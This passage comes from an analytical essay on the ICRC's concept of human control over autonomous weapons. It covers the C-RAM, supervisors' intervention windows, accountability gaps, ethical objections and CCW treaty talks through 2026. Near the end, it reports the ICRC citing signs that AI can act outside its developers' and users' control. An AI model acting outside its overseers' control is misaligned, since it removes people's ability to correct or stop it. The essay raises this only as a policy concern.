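The 2016 paper's contrast between fixed missile defences and mobile, multi-target systems matters for control as well as for legal review. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), a gun that protects military bases, is a good example of a fixed defence. Its only task is to destroy incoming projectiles. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates where the gun may fire. The rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it and can switch it off. The speaker who described it at Versoix knew of no reported civilian harm in 11 years.

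The C-RAM does well on every element. The officer knows what will trigger it, has a long record to consult, can see the airspace and is clearly the person responsible. Another speaker estimated that fixed defences of this kind run autonomously 95% of the time, with people intervening at particular points. So extensive automation does not by itself mean a loss of control.

An armed aircraft might spend 12 hours over a district 50 kilometres square, looking for trucks, artillery and radars. At launch, the officer cannot know which village it will be near in the ninth hour or which trucks will be on the road. Past trials are less useful because the aircraft will meet conditions that the testers did not include. If it loses its radio link, nobody can intervene. The officer still launches the aircraft, but with much less idea of what the launch will lead to. As the ICRC told the CCW that April,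 losing predictability may mean losing control over the weapon's operation.

A weapon's mobility can create risks even when its target is tightly defined. A speaker at Versoix described a ground robot that may attack only one specified object but chooses its own route. The robot could cause harm by driving through a village on the way.

The officer can recover much of this control without changing the software. If the aircraft searches a square two kilometres across for 20 minutes, it covers 1/625 of the area for 1/36 of the time, so the product of area and time falls by a factor of 22,500. The risk to civilians may not fall by the same factor, since the small square might contain a market, but one person can now look at a recent picture of the whole area before launch. The ICRC's idea of control depends mostly on limits on targets, area and time.

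### A supervisor with three seconds

Many weapons also have a human supervisor who can stop them. According to the ICRC's 2019 paper, which drew on a meeting with robotics and AI experts the year before, the supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to take back control or switch the system off.

Suppose a radar detects an object three kilometres from a base, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in ten seconds. If the computer needs three seconds to track and classify it, and the gun has to open fire by the sixth second, the supervisor has three seconds to read the alert, consider whether the object could be a friendly aircraft and press a button to stop the gun from firing. The supervisor can intervene, but has hardly any time and only the information provided by the system whose classification is in question. A mistaken veto could also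 let a rocket through.

The ICRC says human supervision is "not a panacea", partly because most people would defer to the computer, a tendency known as automation bias. Another reason is the "moral buffer", a feeling that responsibility has passed to the machine. Operators of the American Patriot system, for example, trusted it too much. A speaker at Versoix cited a period in which two of the system's 13 engagements apparently struck friendly forces.

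When a participant asked whether such fast systems left realistic time to intervene, a speaker answered that the C-RAM ran only for limited periods. That is sensible, but it gives the operator no extra time once a rocket is in the air. Having three seconds to veto an engagement should count for little. If the C-RAM is acceptable, it is mainly because people have restricted what it can shoot at and kept aircraft out of its way.

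The ICRC seems to have moved closer to this view. In 2019 it called supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". In its October 2025 position paper, it asks for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where they are not feasible, requires a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon.

### Who answers for a bad strike?

Some critics think that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap", in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, but no person is guilty. Such a gap could arise because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A programmer may not know where an army will use the weapon years later, and a commander may not have known that it would choose a particular target.

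The size of the gap depends on the legal standard. A speaker at Versoix, evidently the law professor Paola Gaeta, considered an autonomous weapon that attacks civilians directly. Under the International Criminal Court's standard, a prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer or operator intended the attack or knew with certainty that it would happen. Additional Protocol I requires only that the person knowingly accepted the risk, which closes much of the gap.

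The ICRC's 2016 paper describes cases in which a person would still be criminally liable. A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to commit war crimes is liable. So is a commander who sends an anti-personnel weapon into a populated area when the weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon with unpredictable effects may also be liable if the decision was reckless. The ICRC concluded that there "might not be an accountability gap" as long as a human decides to deploy the weapon.

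If a commander reads a good test report, checks the area and activates an autonomous weapon that then hits a bus, probably nobody has committed a crime. The same is true when a conventional missile malfunctions, so the case does not prove that autonomy creates a new kind of gap in criminal responsibility. Autonomy could make such cases more common, though, and the less a commander understands about a weapon, the harder it may be to prove guilty knowledge. The recklessness rule helps only if courts hold that commanders should not use a weapon they do not understand.

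State responsibility is simpler because it requires no guilty mind. If the strike broke IHL and the state's forces carried it out, the state owes full reparation, including compensation for victims. Gaeta thought this could be a significant deterrent if states applied it faithfully, which is far from certain.

The dispute over accountability continues. The ICRC left accountability outside the scope of its 2025 paper. In March 2026 the chair of the CCW's expert group told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps. Russia and the United States, among others, argued that existing law was enough.

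### Too vague to be law?

Critics often say nobody could tell whether a state had broken a rule requiring "meaningful human control". Control can seemingly be partial, since the commander of a C-RAM controls when it fires but does not choose each rocket it targets. One participant at Versoix, however, wanted to drop the word "meaningful", arguing that control is either present or absent.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from its 2012 directive. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but the difference between judgement and control is important. A pilot who fires a homing missile has exercised judgement but may have no control over it after launch. A rule about judgement is therefore easier to satisfy at the moment of activation than a rule about control, which also raises questions about what happens afterwards.

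In April 2016 the ICRC said that humans had to keep control, "whether 'meaningful', 'appropriate' or 'effective'", and that states should work out the kind and degree. It took no side in the argument over wording. It preferred this approach to defining the problematic weapons, although it thought both might lead to the same result.

The ICRC's position is a good answer to the complaint that "meaningful human control" is vague, because IHL already uses terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", and lawyers have given them content by applying them to cases. It is a weaker answer to the American position, which objects to the word "control", because the ICRC was flexible only about the adjective.

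### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

States have since put both nouns in the same sentence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The version of 18 December 2025 covers all five of the 2016 elements in some form:

| Element, 2016 | ICRC, October 2025 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
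|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Ban use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
| Reliability | Must be good enough for users to direct the weapon at a specific military objective | Test and evaluate, with realistic simulations |
| Human intervention | Supervise, intervene and deactivate where feasible | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |
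| Knowledge | Users must understand the sensors, target profile and likely effects | Train users and give them understandable interfaces |
| Accountability | Outside the paper's scope | Responsibility cannot pass to machines; states must investigate incidents |

Both texts also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The draft adds that a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. The draft says only that states "should" take these measures, whereas the ICRC wants them in binding law.

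Article 36 (2025) had welcomed an earlier draft's link between human control and lawful use as central to the text. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the December draft as too weak because it required human control without clearly banning weapons that lacked it. That ban mattered more to the organisation than the choice of term. It also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some participants in the talks also wanted that language restored, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

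In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC welcomed a new draft that restored all four qualities as requirements for how the weapon operates. It urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control, but criticised the removal of a rule restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The order of "judgement" and "control" was also still under discussion. According to a United Nations transcript of the 2026 talks, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the new version made clear that humans exercise the control.

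The expert group adopted its report in September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which openly criticizes both governments, called the report heavily watered down. On 18 November, during the CCW's review conference, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase it had asked them in 2014 to clarify. Three days later the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether any of it would be binding.

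## Limits or a ban

Campaigners wanted states to ban autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. The ICRC shared many of their worries, but in April 2015 it told the CCW's second meeting of experts that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It did urge states to consider the legal and ethical issues before developing or deploying the weapons any further, which, taken literally, comes close to asking for a pause.

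In April 2016 Lawand again declined to call for a ban, this time before an audience that wanted one. She was giving a keynote in London for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She praised the campaign as "very effective in raising awareness", then said, "We are not calling for an outright ban on AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). In the ICRC's account of the talk, this position too held only "at this time".

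### Why not yet?

The ICRC gave two reasons. It told the CCW in 2015 that its thinking was still evolving as it learned what the technology could do and what armies wanted it for. Outsiders also knew too little about the weapons already in service, so Lawand called information sharing "critical" in London. The ICRC feared that debate about robots of the distant future would draw attention away from the study of existing systems.

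The ICRC had pressed for the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and Lawand led its delegation in the negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so a general dislike of bans does not explain its caution about banning autonomous weapons. The breadth of its definition of these weapons, which included ships' missile defences, may have mattered more, though neither the 2015 statement nor the account of the keynote gives this as a reason.

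The plan relied on states to disclose how they used and restricted their weapons, but the states with the most information to share had the strongest reasons to withhold it. The ICRC also did not say how much knowledge would be enough to decide between limits and a ban.

### A pause, a ban or the law as it stood

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, also thought too little was known about these weapons, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked states to declare national moratoria on certain activities related to the weapons while an international panel worked out a policy. His argument draws on David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology, which held that people at first know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well, and that by the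 time they know more, the technology is available and powerful interests defend it. Heyns noted that armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out using them for attacks.

The ICRC's plan let development continue while states studied the problem. Heyns's plan would have stopped it, and civilians would have gone without any protection the weapons might have offered. That loss is smaller under a moratorium than under a ban, because a state can lift a moratorium. But a national moratorium binds only the state that declares it, which is a serious weakness if rivals keep building.

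Later events fit Heyns's prediction. A UN panel reported in March 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack might already have happened in Libya, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Regulation probably got harder, though it may never have been easy. In October 2013 the United States would support only an "informal, exploratory discussion". Most of the governments that spoke at the UN that month wanted talks, and Costa Rica was unusual in asking states to consider moratoria and an eventual prohibition.

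Their statements appear in *More states speak out at UN* (2013), in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also argues for a pre-emptive ban. The campaign cites blinding lasers, prohibited by a CCW protocol, as a weapon banned "before it was ever developed or used". The claim about development is wrong, since a Chinese manufacturer was already marketing a portable blinding laser in 1995, but the protocol still shows that states can give up a weapon before it spreads.

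The laser precedent is less helpful for a ban on a whole category. The laser protocol prohibits weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently but lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so nobody had to give up a system they depended on. Autonomy is a way of controlling many different weapons, some of which navies had relied on for decades. That precedent therefore supports banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons that states can define by purpose, which is close to what the ICRC proposed years later.

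Other governments, including the United Kingdom and later the United States and Russia, held that existing law was enough. The ICRC partly agreed, telling the CCW in 2015 that these weapons were not being developed in a "legal vacuum" and had to comply with IHL like any others. But governments that accept the same general rules can still apply them differently. For example, two armies that disagree about when an attack begins will make very different checks before launching the same munition, each believing it has obeyed the law.

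States tolerate similar disagreements about proportionality for ordinary bombs, so vagueness alone does not prove that a treaty is needed. The case for new rules depends on the user not knowing exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit, a problem particular to these weapons.

### If the machine obeyed the law

Better technology may reduce doubts about whether machines can comply with IHL, but it would not remove the ICRC's ethical objection. In 2015 the ICRC asked delegates whether, and in what circumstances, it would be morally acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield without human intervention. It spoke of a "sense of deep discomfort" with weapons that put force beyond human control, and Lawand used the same phrase in London. Discomfort is a weak argument, because people can be uncomfortable with things that turn out to be harmless, although the Martens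 Clause gives public conscience some legal weight.

The ICRC developed the argument in a report on ethics in April 2018, after a round table with outside experts the previous August. The report separated reasoning about results, such as whether these weapons would kill fewer civilians, from reasoning about the process that leads to a death. The argument from process runs roughly like this:

1. Killing someone in war is justifiable only if a moral agent decides to do it and can answer for the decision.
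2. Software is not a moral agent.
3. When a weapon selects a person by itself, no moral agent has decided to kill that person.
4. The killing is therefore wrong even if the person was a lawful target.

This argument is about human agency. A related one is about the dignity of the victim, whom the weapon treats as a match for a sensor profile without anyone considering whether that person has to die.

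The law allows a sniper to shoot an enemy soldier who is washing in a river, but some snipers would hold their fire. A sentry gun with flawless targeting software would shoot every time, unless somebody had programmed it to spare bathers. The ICRC made a similar point in its November 2018 news release, arguing that only humans can "show mercy and compassion". This objection applies even to a weapon that complies with the law, because the law does not require mercy towards a soldier who is still a lawful target.

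The main objection is that caring about the process could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill six. Using soldiers would mean four more deaths, and it is hard to see how being shot by a frightened soldier respects those people's dignity. Heyns recorded a version of this objection in 2013, which held that rejecting the technology altogether might itself fail to protect life. Existing weapons are also a problem for the concern with process, because artillery has always killed people whom no gunner saw or thought of sparing.

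A defender of the ethical argument can reply that the law of war already bans some methods regardless of how many people they kill. States banned blinding lasers, for example, even though these weapons leave their victims alive. But they did so because of the suffering the lasers cause, not because of how anyone selects the victims. The artillery comparison is harder to answer. A gunner chooses to hit a particular trench at a particular time, while an officer who sends a munition to find and attack infantry overnight has chosen neither the place nor the moment. But this difference is one of degree, growing with the distance and time over which the weapon searches, so it supports tight limits more clearly than a complete ban.

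The argument also does not fit well with a distinction between human targets and objects. A munition that finds a tank kills the crew, and its software takes no more account of them than it would of infantry in a field. A person's legal status can change much faster than a tank's, which is the better reason for the distinction.

### From a question to two prohibitions

By November 2018 the ICRC had answered the question it put to states in 2015. Before that month's CCW meeting, it said that a weapon should not be able to make its own "decision" about whom to kill. Lawand told reporters, "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans," because humans are the ones who apply the law and have to respect it. This is a firmer statement of principle than the 2016 talk, though Lawand was again speaking for the ICRC.

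The ICRC still asked states to limit the weapons' tasks, targets, surroundings, movement and time in operation. Peter Maurer, its president at the time, said that keeping human control "means we need limits on autonomy". Asking for limits is consistent with Lawand's statement if a person who sets narrow enough limits has, in effect, made the decision. An officer who switches on a C-RAM has decided to destroy incoming rockets, but it is much less plausible that an officer who switches on an anti-personnel gun has decided to kill each person it later selects. In 2019 the ICRC said that anti-personnel systems raised the sharpest ethical concerns.

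In May 2021 the ICRC called for binding rules in two parts. States should prohibit:

- autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people

They should restrict all the others. These weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and within a limited area, away from civilians, and under human supervision that allows someone to intervene.

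Under these rules, a ship's Phalanx could stay in service, and so could a munition that attacks radars, if its users kept it to a small area without civilians and could call it off. The sentry gun that fires on people would be illegal everywhere, even on the fenced strip for which a national reviewer might have approved it. The ICRC's proposal removes that discretion, but it also bans some uses that would have endangered no civilians. The broader ban may be justified, because an army that owns such a gun can move it to a village, and a flat prohibition is easier to check than a requirement to keep the gun in a fenced area.

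Lawand had left the arms unit in 2020, so the ICRC's 2021 position is not evidence of Lawand's own view. The position does follow from the earlier work. The ICRC had said in 2015 that its thinking would change. In 2021 it still declined to call for a ban on autonomous weapons as a class, but it had concluded that prohibition was the only adequate limit for some of them.

### A treaty by 2026

The ICRC took its new position to the CCW's review conference in December 2021, which ended without an agreement to negotiate. Neil Davison, a policy adviser who had worked in Lawand's unit, called the outcome "a real missed opportunity", the Cyprus Mail reported. In 2023, after another meeting of the CCW's expert group, the ICRC urged states to formally launch negotiations, noting that they had been discussing the subject for over ten years.

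That October the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed directly to world leaders. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross* asked states to negotiate a binding treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026". They accepted that IHL already applied, but argued that without a specific agreement states could disagree about how it did.

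States did make some progress on a text, which Spoljaric (2025) acknowledged in *Preserving human control over the use of force* while repeating the appeal. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

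By August 2026, a treaty could no longer be finished that year. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states to use the November review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. It described autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and gave their spread as the reason for urgency, whereas in 2015 the ICRC had treated existing weapons mainly as a source of lessons.

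### The review conference of November 2026

Governments arrived with incompatible proposals. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call on CCW members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives these figures and compares the proposals with the final decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed a slower timetable, which Løvold (2026) describes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

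| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that states could put a non-binding document into effect without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is reasonable for technical standards such as testing methods, but weaker for a rule against targeting people, which the ICRC wants because it should not change with the technology.

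EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel shared Washington's resistance to binding rules, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The conference never adopted one, and delegates carried on informally. Løvold followed the text through the last night. The pro-treaty majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. For the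 ICRC, losing that reference was at least as serious as losing "negotiate", because its whole proposal was to prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest.

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must write an instrument by consensus on how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it, without prejudging the instrument's nature. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

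Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The group must now write the instrument itself. But the recommendation on its legal form also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 just as they could in 2026. Any such protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

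The ICRC (2026) said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to 日本時事新聞, it found some encouragement in the large majority in favour of negotiations and pointed to signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users. It again asked for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restricts the rest. The expert group had left both prohibitions out of the text it adopted in September, although the prohibition on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

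On 24 November Spoljaric took the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also hold vetoes. In *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) argued that no weapon should take the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The CCW's experts are due to start work on the instrument on 1 March 2027.
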